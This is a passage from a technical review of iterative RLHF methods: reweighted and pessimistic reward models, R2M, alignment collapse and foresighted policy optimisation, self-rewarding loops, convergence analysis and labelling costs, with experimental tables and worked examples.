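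Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give those pairs more weight. They multiply each pair's term in the reward model's loss by $w$, the importance weight that Nguyen and colleagues used for DPO. This weight is the probability that the pair appears with $y_w$ preferred under the current policy, divided by the same probability under the SFT policy. Each probability is the product of the prompt's probability, the probabilities of the two responses and the probability that people prefer $y_w$. Only the response probabilities depend on the policy, so the other factors cancel and $w$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ for one response times the same ratio for the other. With enough pairs, minimising the weighted loss gives the same reward model as training on new labels for the current policy's responses.

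Weighting the pairs can greatly increase the number needed. The paper's upper limit on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest possible weight, and the relevant term shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a largest weight of 10 requires about 100 times as many pairs for the same guarantee. In practice, a few pairs may dominate the loss. If the logarithm of $w$ is normally distributed with variance $v$, the weighted dataset has an effective size of only $e^{-v}$ times its actual size. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 labelled pairs. If each response's log-ratio had a standard deviation of 2, $v$ would be 8 and those pairs would be equivalent to about 93 unweighted ones.

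To avoid this, they raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in the language-model experiments. A pair with a weight of one in a million then gets a weight of 0.986. This stabilises the loss but removes most of the correction.

The full method trains a new reward model after every 100,000 policy samples. It also resets PPO's value function (its estimate of the expected reward) and starts measuring the KL penalty against the latest policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately by training a 1B Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and scoring its summaries with an 8B gold reward model.

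| Training | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference updated | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model trained twice | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model trained three times | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from updating the KL reference, which needs no new reward model. Retraining the reward model adds between 1 and 4 points, though each result comes from a single run. Changing the strength of the weights made no consistent difference in another set of single runs, where powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO helped, but less than the full method.

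The full method raised the 1B model's average win rate over three random seeds from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%, and the 6.9B model's from 64.9% with GRPO to 79.8% in a single run. Gains on short chatbot responses were only about 3 points. Every comparison used the same labels, and on summaries the full method used no more policy samples than PPO. Training the 1B model took 19% longer in total. Retraining the reward model more often, after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples, gave worse results, possibly because the value function had to be relearned each time.

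Reweighting can correct a compromise in the reward model's fit that favours the wrong responses, but it can't supply evidence about responses the SFT policy never produced. It also requires the SFT policy's probabilities, so it can't use comparisons of responses from unknown models.

### Training a pessimistic reward model

Another approach is to look for responses that the reward model overrates and lower their scores before the policy can exploit them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model against a policy that searches for high scores:

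$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, r(x,y)\Big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_R(r)$$

The policy tries to make the difference in the brackets large, and the reward model tries to make it small while still predicting the labels. ($\mathcal{L}_R$ is here the sum of the Bradley-Terry losses, and $\beta$ weights that loss instead of a KL penalty.)

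Training two models against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid this by using best-of-$n$ sampling as the policy. For a given reward model, this gets the highest average score possible when selecting from the same $n$ samples, so there is no policy to train. At each step, they sample 64 responses from the SFT policy and lower the highest score relative to that of the reference policy's response. The other part of the loss keeps the reward model's predictions accurate.

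A simplified case shows how the evidence limits the pessimism. The reference policy always gives answer A, and the search finds answer B whenever B scores higher. If people compared the two answers $N$ times and B won a share $q$ of them, the best score gap $g$ in favour of B satisfies

$$\sigma(g) = q - \frac{1}{\beta N}$$

as long as $g$ stays positive. With $\beta = 10$, the value in the experiments, and B winning eight of ten comparisons, the gap falls only from 1.39 to 1.32. If B won a single comparison, the gap is 2.20 instead of infinite. If nobody compared B with anything, lowering its score costs nothing, and the score falls until B no longer beats A.

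The paper proves that the resulting best-of-$n$ policy does nearly as well as any other best-of-$n$ policy that the dataset covers, if the reward model can represent the true reward. Xu and colleagues then trained 1B Pythia policies with PPO to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows their win rates against human summaries, judged by a 32B language model, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

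| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a useless policy and the pessimistic one produced a good policy. The good policy had a KL divergence of 114 nats from the reference, so a large divergence does not necessarily indicate overoptimisation. But the best results with the two reward models were almost the same, so on this task pessimism served more as a substitute for the KL penalty than as a way to improve the policy. Against six other policies trained on the same data, the pessimistic version won between 50.1% and 72.0% of direct comparisons. All the methods used the same amount of labelled data, but the pessimistic reward model needed extra compute to generate and score 64 responses per prompt.

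This is only partial co-updating. The search changes with every update to the reward model, but it always samples from the SFT policy, and the reward model stays frozen once PPO begins. A flaw that occurs in one in 10,000 SFT responses appears in fewer than 1% of sets of 64, so the search could easily miss it and PPO could still exploit it later. As with χPO, pessimism can protect the policy from bad responses that nobody has compared, but it may also keep the policy from finding good ones.

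### Training on the reward model's own rankings

R2M (real-time aligned reward model) updates the reward model at every step without new labels or reweighted old ones. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also give the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, its internal vectors for each response. They found that hidden states are more similar between two preferred or two rejected responses than between a preferred response and a rejected one. Hidden states also change as the policy trains, so they could help the reward model adapt as the policy changes.

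An added attention layer picks out relevant information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The new information gets little weight at first and more as training goes on. At each step, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as the winner and loser, and uses them to update the attention layer and the final scoring layer. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the extra compute is small.

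The reward model itself produces the labels for these updates. If it wrongly scores one response 1 point above another, and these are the highest and lowest scores in the group, the Bradley-Terry loss widens the gap further, with a weight of 0.27. The update can't directly reverse a ranking, and repeated updates on the same mistake could start a feedback loop. But the updates may still help indirectly, because the best and worst responses in a group are usually easier to rank than two similar ones, so most of the labels may be right. The new layer could learn from them which hidden states go with good responses, which could help it rank closer pairs.

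That works only if the reward model's errors are fairly random. Huang and colleagues illustrate overoptimisation with a reward model that gives high scores to apologies. If some of the policy's responses contained apologies, R2M would tend to label those responses as winners and learn the same error from their hidden states. R2M also has a loss term that spreads out nearly equal scores, which would amplify a consistent error along with real differences in quality.

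The experiments used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B and win rates on Reddit summaries for Pythia 2.8B.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
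| Reward model trained on more labelled pairs first | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M with no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating only the scoring layer on its own rankings helped on AlpacaEval but reduced the win rate on summaries by more than 8 points. Adding the hidden states made the updates help on both tasks. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 25.4%, so the extra layer alone doesn't explain the gain.

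The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The labels for these pairs didn't come from the reward model, so R2M must have corrected some of its errors. But the pairs cover a fixed set of responses, whereas overoptimisation depends on how the reward model misjudges the responses that the policy learns to favour. The policy also received higher rewards during training with R2M, but this isn't evidence of quality because the reward model had been trained to spread its scores. A theorem in the paper shows that using hidden states can lower an upper bound on the reward error, but lowering that bound doesn't guarantee smaller errors in practice.

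Other ways of creating labels have had mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method by Lang and colleagues that groups the policy's responses by meaning and labels one from the largest group as the winner. On Reddit summaries with the 1B model, the method's win rate averaged 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and varied widely between runs. The most common answer may be a reasonable guess when a question has one correct answer, but there is less reason to expect the most common summary to be the best.

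Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use the reward model's scores more selectively. They add a second output that predicts the average score for each prompt. Responses scoring well above the average become positive examples and those well below it become negative ones, while early updates leave out those near it. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and training a policy with the improved model raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 51.7% to 54.2%. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy in training finds responses that expose the reward model's weaknesses. However, the reward model's own scores are least reliable as labels for those same responses.

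## When does updating both models make things worse?

Retraining a reward model on the current policy's responses creates a feedback loop, in which the policy determines which responses are labelled, those labels shape the next reward model, and that reward model changes the policy. This often helps, because the new labels fall on responses that the current reward model overrates. But the labels cover only what the policy writes, and the reward model's scores for other responses are guesses. If a wrong score leads the policy towards worse responses, the next labels come from those responses, and the next reward model's guesses may be no better. Fresh labels don't guarantee stability. Online training collapsed until Asghari and colleagues added their affirmative nudge. If the policy also labels the responses, the loop receives no outside evidence.

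### A reward model can fit its data and still mislead

Suppose a response is just a number $y$, say its level of detail, and its true quality is $U(y) = 4y - y^2$. Quality peaks at 4 when $y = 2$ and is back to zero when $y = 4$. The reward model can learn only a score proportional to $y$, so $r(y) = wy$. The policy always gives the response $y = \theta$, and labellers report its quality without error. After every small change to the policy, the developers retrain the reward model until it fits, which gives

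$$w = \frac{U(\theta)}{\theta} = 4 - \theta$$

At $\theta = 1$, the reward model gives the response its correct score of 3 and correctly predicts that more detail would improve it. At $\theta = 3$, it again gives the correct score of 3 and makes the same prediction, but more detail now lowers quality. Training continues to $\theta = 4$, where quality is zero. Both models stop changing there because $w$ is also zero. Every reward model along the way had no error on its training data.

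Keeping old responses doesn't help a reward model this simple. A line fitted to responses spread evenly from 0 to $\theta$ would move the policy even further, to about 5.3. A reward model with an extra $y^2$ term could represent quality exactly, but it would need labels at more than one value of $y$ to find both coefficients.

### The leader-follower analysis

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is the follower, and it always retrains to the minimum of its loss on the policy's responses, $\phi^*(\theta)$. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the usual objective of expected reward minus a KL penalty, the leader's full objective is

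$$F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

The policy's parameters appear twice, so the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which PPO and similar algorithms estimate while treating the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the other term the *parameter-steering gradient*. It measures how a change in the policy would affect the policy's reward by altering the next reward model. In the example (without a KL penalty), $J = w\theta$, so the ordinary gradient is $4 - \theta$ and the steering gradient is $-\theta$. Their sum, $4 - 2\theta$, is zero at the true optimum of 2, while the ordinary gradient is zero only at 4.

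The full gradient works here because the retrained reward model always scores the policy's current response correctly, so $F$ equals true quality. If the labels were biased, $F$ would include the bias. The steering term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model toward higher scores, so a policy trained on the full gradient could learn to make the bias worse.

To calculate the steering term, Gauthier and colleagues use *influence functions*, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a model's parameters. They prove that following the full gradient is the same as ordinary training on an adjusted reward:

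$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \bar g \cdot \mathcal{I}(x,y), \qquad \mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on one response, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the reward over the policy's responses. The added term is roughly how much training the reward model on this response would raise the average reward of the policy's responses.

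They call the failure that follows from leaving this term out *alignment collapse*, and say that retraining on exploitative responses reinforces the errors behind them. That wording can mislead, because accurate labels lower the score of an overrated response and so don't reinforce that particular error. As in the example, a wrong prediction about where to go next persists instead. Their appendix similarly describes the policy moving into new errors by the time the reward model has corrected the old ones.

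### A correction from two checkpoints

Nobody can invert $H$ for a large reward model, because it has a row for every parameter. The proposed method, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), replaces it with the identity matrix. It also considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. With a squared-error loss, the correction becomes

$$-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\|^2$$

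where $U$ is true quality and $\gamma$ sets the strength. This lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. In the example with one number, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 makes training stop at about 2.5 instead of 4, with a quality of 3.8.

The difficulty is that the formula contains the true quality, which is the very thing the reward model is supposed to estimate. If $\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ happened to equal 1, the corrected reward would simply be $U$. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate the correction from successive versions of the reward model. A single gradient step of size $\eta$ on a response changes its score by about $-\eta\,(r-U)\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$, which has the same form as the correction. The estimate is just the latest change in score:

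$$r_{\phi_t}(x,y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$$

If new labels have just lowered a response's score, the score is probably still too high. Suppose the latest update lowered one response's score from 3.0 to 2.6 and raised another's from 2.0 to 2.1. Adding twice each change to the new scores gives 1.8 and 2.3, so training now favours the second response. For pairwise comparisons, the method adjusts the gap between the two scores in the same way. The estimate is approximate because the latest update used other responses, and a response's score can also change because of noise or a superficial resemblance to those responses.

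### What the experiments support

In the main simulation, a response is a list of ten numbers, and true quality is a narrow peak around one target. The reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 steps against the reward model, which then trains on the 50 most recent responses. Under standard training, the policy moved toward the peak and then drifted away. FPO reached the peak using the version of the correction that has access to true quality. The result held over five random seeds.

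Tests of standard training without the correction are more useful for developers. Enlarging the reward model to 256 units per layer largely removed the collapse. With the small reward model, keeping up to 500 recent responses did not reliably prevent collapse, but keeping the entire history brought the policy close to the peak. So collapse was most likely when the reward model could not represent true quality, and a larger reward model or a full response history did much of what FPO is meant to do.

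The language-model test used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as the policy. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the response with the highest selection score. They then updated the reward model on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of Llama 3.2 1B. The frozen copy was also the *oracle*, the source of "true" preferences. Afterwards, Qwen3.5-9B compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

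| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle access against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO from two checkpoints against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with oracle access against FPO from two checkpoints | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is hard to attribute to foresight. Standard training queried the oracle on one response per step, while this version of FPO queried it on all eight candidates before choosing. With that much access, a developer could simply pick the response the oracle scores highest, and the study doesn't compare FPO with that method. The oracle is also an odd stand-in for people, because it scores a response by its probability under the frozen model, which is the model the policy started from. Selecting for that score keeps the policy close to its starting point, much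 as a KL penalty would.

Developers could use only the version with two checkpoints, and its advantage is small. Its win rate falls to 52.5% if ties count as half a win. The result comes from one training run, and the reported p-value of 0.029 is for a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The estimate of the reward model's error worked well, matching the direction of the true error in 93% of cases. In 45% of the steps, it changed which response the policy trained on.

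The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points in the ten-dimensional simulation, and the assumption failed at all of them. Even so, the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. In the language-model test, they trained only the reward model's last layer, which makes its loss convex. This suits the theory but doesn't show whether FPO works when the whole reward model is trained. A 9B model is also a fairly weak judge of factual accuracy, and none of the comparisons include the untrained policy.

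### When the policy labels its own responses

In all the loops above, the labels come from something other than the policy. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the policy label its own responses in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, selected to agree with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of 5, and DPO trained it on the best and worst. The next round used the new model both to write and to score responses.

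Two rounds of this raised the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. In blind comparisons, the researchers also preferred the later models' responses. But average response length rose from 1,092 to 2,552, and this win rate does not correct for length. Training on examples of judging had already raised the model's agreement with human rankings of response pairs from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds raised it only to 81.7%, so most of the improvement in its judging came from human data. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually.

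*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tests whether also training the judge can delay this. The model takes on a third role, comparing two of its own judgements of the same response, and DPO trains it on the preferred judgements as well as the preferred responses. The experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and ran for four rounds, with judge training only in the first two. Both methods in the table included a control on response length.

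| Round | Self-rewarding: win rate | Meta-rewarding: win rate | Self-rewarding: agreement with GPT-4 | Meta-rewarding: agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.5% | 25.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 55.1% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 55.7% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% |

The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. The other columns show how often the model agreed with GPT-4 about pairs of responses from the original Llama model, with ties counted as half. By the fourth round, self-rewarding's win rate had nearly stopped improving, while meta-rewarding's was still rising. But neither method's model agreed with GPT-4 much more often than chance on these pairs, and the gains in agreement with human rankings did not last through the later rounds.

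Judge training also introduced a bias toward higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the model chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. With so many scores near the maximum, the judge had less room to separate good responses from better ones.

### Why the gains fade

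*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version for small models in which the policy's own implicit reward serves as the judge. The response that the policy already favours is therefore always labelled the winner. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.2 higher for the worse of two responses, which implies 55% confidence that this response is better. Self-labelling records it as a certain win, and DPO widens the margin. If the label were 55% instead, the gradient would be exactly zero, because the label would match the policy's current confidence. The whole update comes from rounding 55% up to 100%. The paper proves that such a loop converges under some conditions, but the resulting preferences may still be wrong.

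The effect is easiest to see when the reward is the policy's own log-probability, the case that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses. If each round reaches the optimum of the standard objective with the latest policy as its reference, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

In the first section's example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, the most common response is also the worst. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.66 after one round, 0.87 after two and 0.98 after three, so the average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.02. If the most common response had been the best, the same loop would have worked very well. Self-rewarding can therefore help a model more reliably use what it has already learned, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that mathematics and reasoning improved least.

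A prompted judge is less circular, because a model may recognise a flaw in a response that it would still have written. This adds only limited information, and small models may have little of it. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B score its own responses, and it gave about 80% of them a 4 out of 5, which leaves little difference between the responses chosen as best and worst.

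CREAM is meant to reduce the damage by having the previous round's model rank the responses too. It softens the labels where the two rankings disagree, which improved the alignment of 7B models. But like an ensemble, it can't detect an error that both models make.

The responses may also become too similar to learn from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to score the preferred and rejected responses in a self-rewarding run with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold over the rounds, and the responses' hidden representations converged. The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the two responses, so it shrinks as well. The method proposed in the paper, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, takes rejected responses from the original model when those score lower, and preferred responses from a temporary model trained one step ahead. It reached a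 win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar compute.

Xu and colleagues did the opposite and still got good results. They asked the model for one response worth 10 out of 10 and another worth 3, and labelled the first as better. In later rounds they raised the lower target to 5 and then 9 to narrow the gap. Both findings can hold if what matters is whether the label is correct. A correctly labelled close pair teaches the model a fine distinction, but if a weak judge has to guess the label, the pair teaches mostly noise. In Xu and colleagues' method, the prompts determine the label, so no judge has to tell the responses apart.

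Reusing prompts may also contribute to the decline. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 8B policy that judged its own responses had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of about 22% after the second round, both with and without an adjustment for length. After the third round, one had fallen to 17% and the other to 20%. Performance also declined in a loop based on implicit rewards. Both loops used the same prompts every round, and the researchers suggest that new prompts might help. Self-labelling does not always stop helping this early. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports gains in mathematics through the fourth model when the model judges individual steps of a solution, which may be easier to judge reliably than a whole answer.

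### Does repeated training settle down?

Even perfect labels don't ensure that the loop behaves well. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, assume that the preferences are fixed and known, so no reward model can make mistakes. They then study what repeated rounds of IPO do. In this report's notation, the policy after each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{q_t(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

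Here $q_t(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response sampled for comparison. A share $\lambda$ of those samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference policy follows the latest policy, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

If the policy settles down, $\pi_{t+1}$ equals $\pi_t$, and solving for it gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(y)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\Big)$$

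An $\alpha$ of 0.9 therefore weakens the penalty tenfold. When preferences follow a consistent order, the policy concentrates on the top response as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and with $\alpha = 1$ it eventually produces only that response. Because that response is the preferred one here, the policy loses variety more than quality. In a loop with an imperfect reward model, the policy could instead concentrate on a response that the reward model scores too highly.

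Preferences can also run in a circle, for example when people compare different pairs on different qualities. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. As the policy moves toward A, response C becomes the best answer to it, and then B becomes the best answer to C. With all samples from the current policy and a fixed reference, the policy oscillates if $\beta$ is below 0.17. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the threshold rises to 0.40, and with $\alpha = 1$ the balanced policy is unstable at any $\beta$. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges, whatever the preferences, if

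$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1$$

where $P$ is the table of preference probabilities and the norm is the largest singular value of the table after subtracting one half from every entry. Developers can meet this condition by keeping a fixed reference policy, strengthening the penalty or mixing in responses from a fixed source.

They tested the equations on human ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset, using four responses per prompt. Oscillation and concentration both increased with $\alpha$ and with $\lambda/\beta$, as predicted. But these were calculations over fixed responses, and no language model was trained. Circular preferences were also rare, with 118 cases against 4,924 with a consistent order, even though the researchers made them more likely by comparing responses on a randomly chosen quality each time. Concentration therefore seems more likely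 than oscillation to be a problem in practice.

### Conditions for a corrective loop

Independent labels matter most, because without them the loop can't detect errors that the policy and its judge share. The fading gains of self-rewarding fit this, as do the steady improvements that Wolf and colleagues saw with new gold labels. The comparison is indirect, because the two kinds of experiment differ in models, data and tests. Independence also isn't sufficient. When the meta-rewarding experiments used a separate 34B reward model as the judge, the first round gave a win rate of 24.6%, against 27.9% with the policy's own judgements. The researchers suspect that the separate model favoured long responses.

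Simulations give good support for keeping old data. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiments, keeping the full history nearly eliminated the collapse. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, which used quite different models from Gauthier's, pooling labels worked best. The benefit could be smaller with real people, because their standards may change.

There is less evidence on reward-model capacity, and the only direct test is a simulation with ten numbers per response. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to overoptimise, which is consistent with the simulation, but they tested a single round without retraining. We don't know how large a reward model must be for real human preferences, because nobody can check whether it is able to represent them.

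There is a clear reason to train on varied responses, but the evidence that they help is mostly indirect. Wolf and colleagues got better results by restarting the policy each round than by continuing from one that had lost variety, and Wang and colleagues' temporal self-rewarding method gained from bringing back the original model's responses. Both changes also affected the quality of the responses and the policy's distance from its starting point, so neither result shows the effect of variety alone. The responses also have to differ in ways the labeller can judge correctly, or the extra pairs will mainly add noise.

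## When is one round enough, and what do developers do now?

Independent labels help a training loop correct its errors, but they cost money, and each extra round adds compute and delay. One round on fixed data is often enough if the preferred responses are much better than the policy's own, or if training won't change the policy much. Most recent published recipes use fresh responses, but they get their rewards more from automatic checks and language-model judges than from new rounds of human labelling.

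### What each regime costs

| Regime | Labels | Responses generated during training | Reward-model training | Waits for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-data DPO | One batch | None | None | One |
| Fresh responses, frozen reward model | One batch | Several per prompt, every round | Once | One |
| Reward model retrained between rounds | One batch per round | Several per prompt, every round, plus the pairs to label | Once per round | One per round |
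| Reward model updated throughout training | A few after every step | Several per prompt, every step | A small update every step | One per step |

Static-data DPO requires the least in every column of the table, and methods such as DP3O gain some of the benefit of fresh responses with less training time than iterative DPO. The main obstacle to continuous updates is waiting for labels. Asghari and colleagues' 200,000 simulated choices came in 3,125 batches of 64. If people had made those choices and each batch had taken an hour to come back, the waits would have totalled 130 days. Any saving in labels would have to justify that delay.

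### The same labels in one batch or four

The prices and times in this example budget are invented. A developer buys 20,000 labels at $2 each. Annotators complete 5,000 a week, and checking a batch takes three days, whatever its size. Each policy training run takes two days, costs $5,000 and samples 200,000 responses. Reward-model training is cheap enough to ignore. In the four-round version, the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far, and the policy restarts from the SFT policy each round.

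| | One batch of 20,000 | Four rounds of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of labels | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of policy training | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Responses sampled during policy training | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Comparisons processed by reward models | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| First trained policy | Day 33 | Day 12 |
| Final policy | Day 33 | Day 48 |

Four rounds cost a third more than one and take 15 days longer, although they produce a usable policy much sooner. The extra cost depends on the price of a label. If experts charge $20 per label, four rounds cost only 4% more than one. If a language model supplies labels for a cent each, four rounds cost almost four times as much as one.

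The extra $15,000 could instead buy 7,500 more labels, so four rounds should be compared with a single batch of 27,500. More labels on the original policy's responses may not help much. Under Aouad and colleagues' upper limit, if 1% of responses are relevant to any given prompt, going from 20,000 to 27,500 labels raises the best possible gain from 3.46 to 3.55 standard deviations.

Labels on a newer policy's responses can be much more useful if that policy has started to exploit an error. In the earlier example, one response in a thousand has a flaw, so a batch of 20,000 pairs from the SFT policy includes about 40 in which exactly one response has it. If one ideal round of best-of-4 raises the flaw's share to 0.4%, the next 5,000 pairs include about 40 more. But if training barely changes the policy, new pairs are no more informative than old ones, and a single batch is the better choice.

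In this schedule, annotators also sit idle for five days each round. Developers could have them label the previous policy's responses in the meantime. Tang and colleagues found that slightly outdated responses did no harm, so this might barely reduce quality.

### When fixed data are enough

DPO on static data depends heavily on the quality of the preferred responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They collected five responses to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a 27B reward model, and ran DPO on different pairings. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The SFT model scored 12.7%.

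| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the preferred response added up to 10.7 points, but changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9. The gap between the two responses also widens in the first four rows, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses stayed the same.

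Their theory gives a reason. Suppose the preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$. When responses $a$ and $b$ appear together, the odds that $a$ is the preferred one are $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's margin equals the logarithm of these odds, which gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

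If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the result is $\pi_w$, so DPO learns to imitate the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of these responses limits how well the policy can perform.

That is too strict for the smaller values of $\beta$ that developers normally use. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their probabilities among the preferred responses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy answers C more than 99.9% of the time. A policy trained with DPO can therefore give the best of the preferred responses far more consistently than the dataset does, but the dataset contains no direct evidence for better responses that are missing from it.

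A developer who already has excellent responses may not need comparisons. Fine-tuning on the best responses alone scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, close to DPO's 36.5%. DPO had a clearer advantage on other tests, such as TruthfulQA (62.2% against 57.1%). Sampling 10% of the data fresh from the policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

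Fixed data can also be enough when the best responses are close to what the policy already writes, as in one of Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks. It works well for a short final stage too, because DPO on static data often improves a policy early in the run and harms it later.

A small labelling budget is also a reason to use one round. Splitting a few thousand labels across four rounds could leave the first reward model barely better than chance, as in Gao and colleagues' runs with the least data. But Wolf and colleagues saw gains from rounds of only 1,000 instructions, so this isn't a firm rule.

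### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers who collect new labels can get more from them by choosing the pairs carefully. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, using iterative DPO on Llama 3 8B. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, giving 28 possible pairs. The researchers computed a margin for every pair from the policy's implicit rewards, then had a gold reward model label one pair per prompt.

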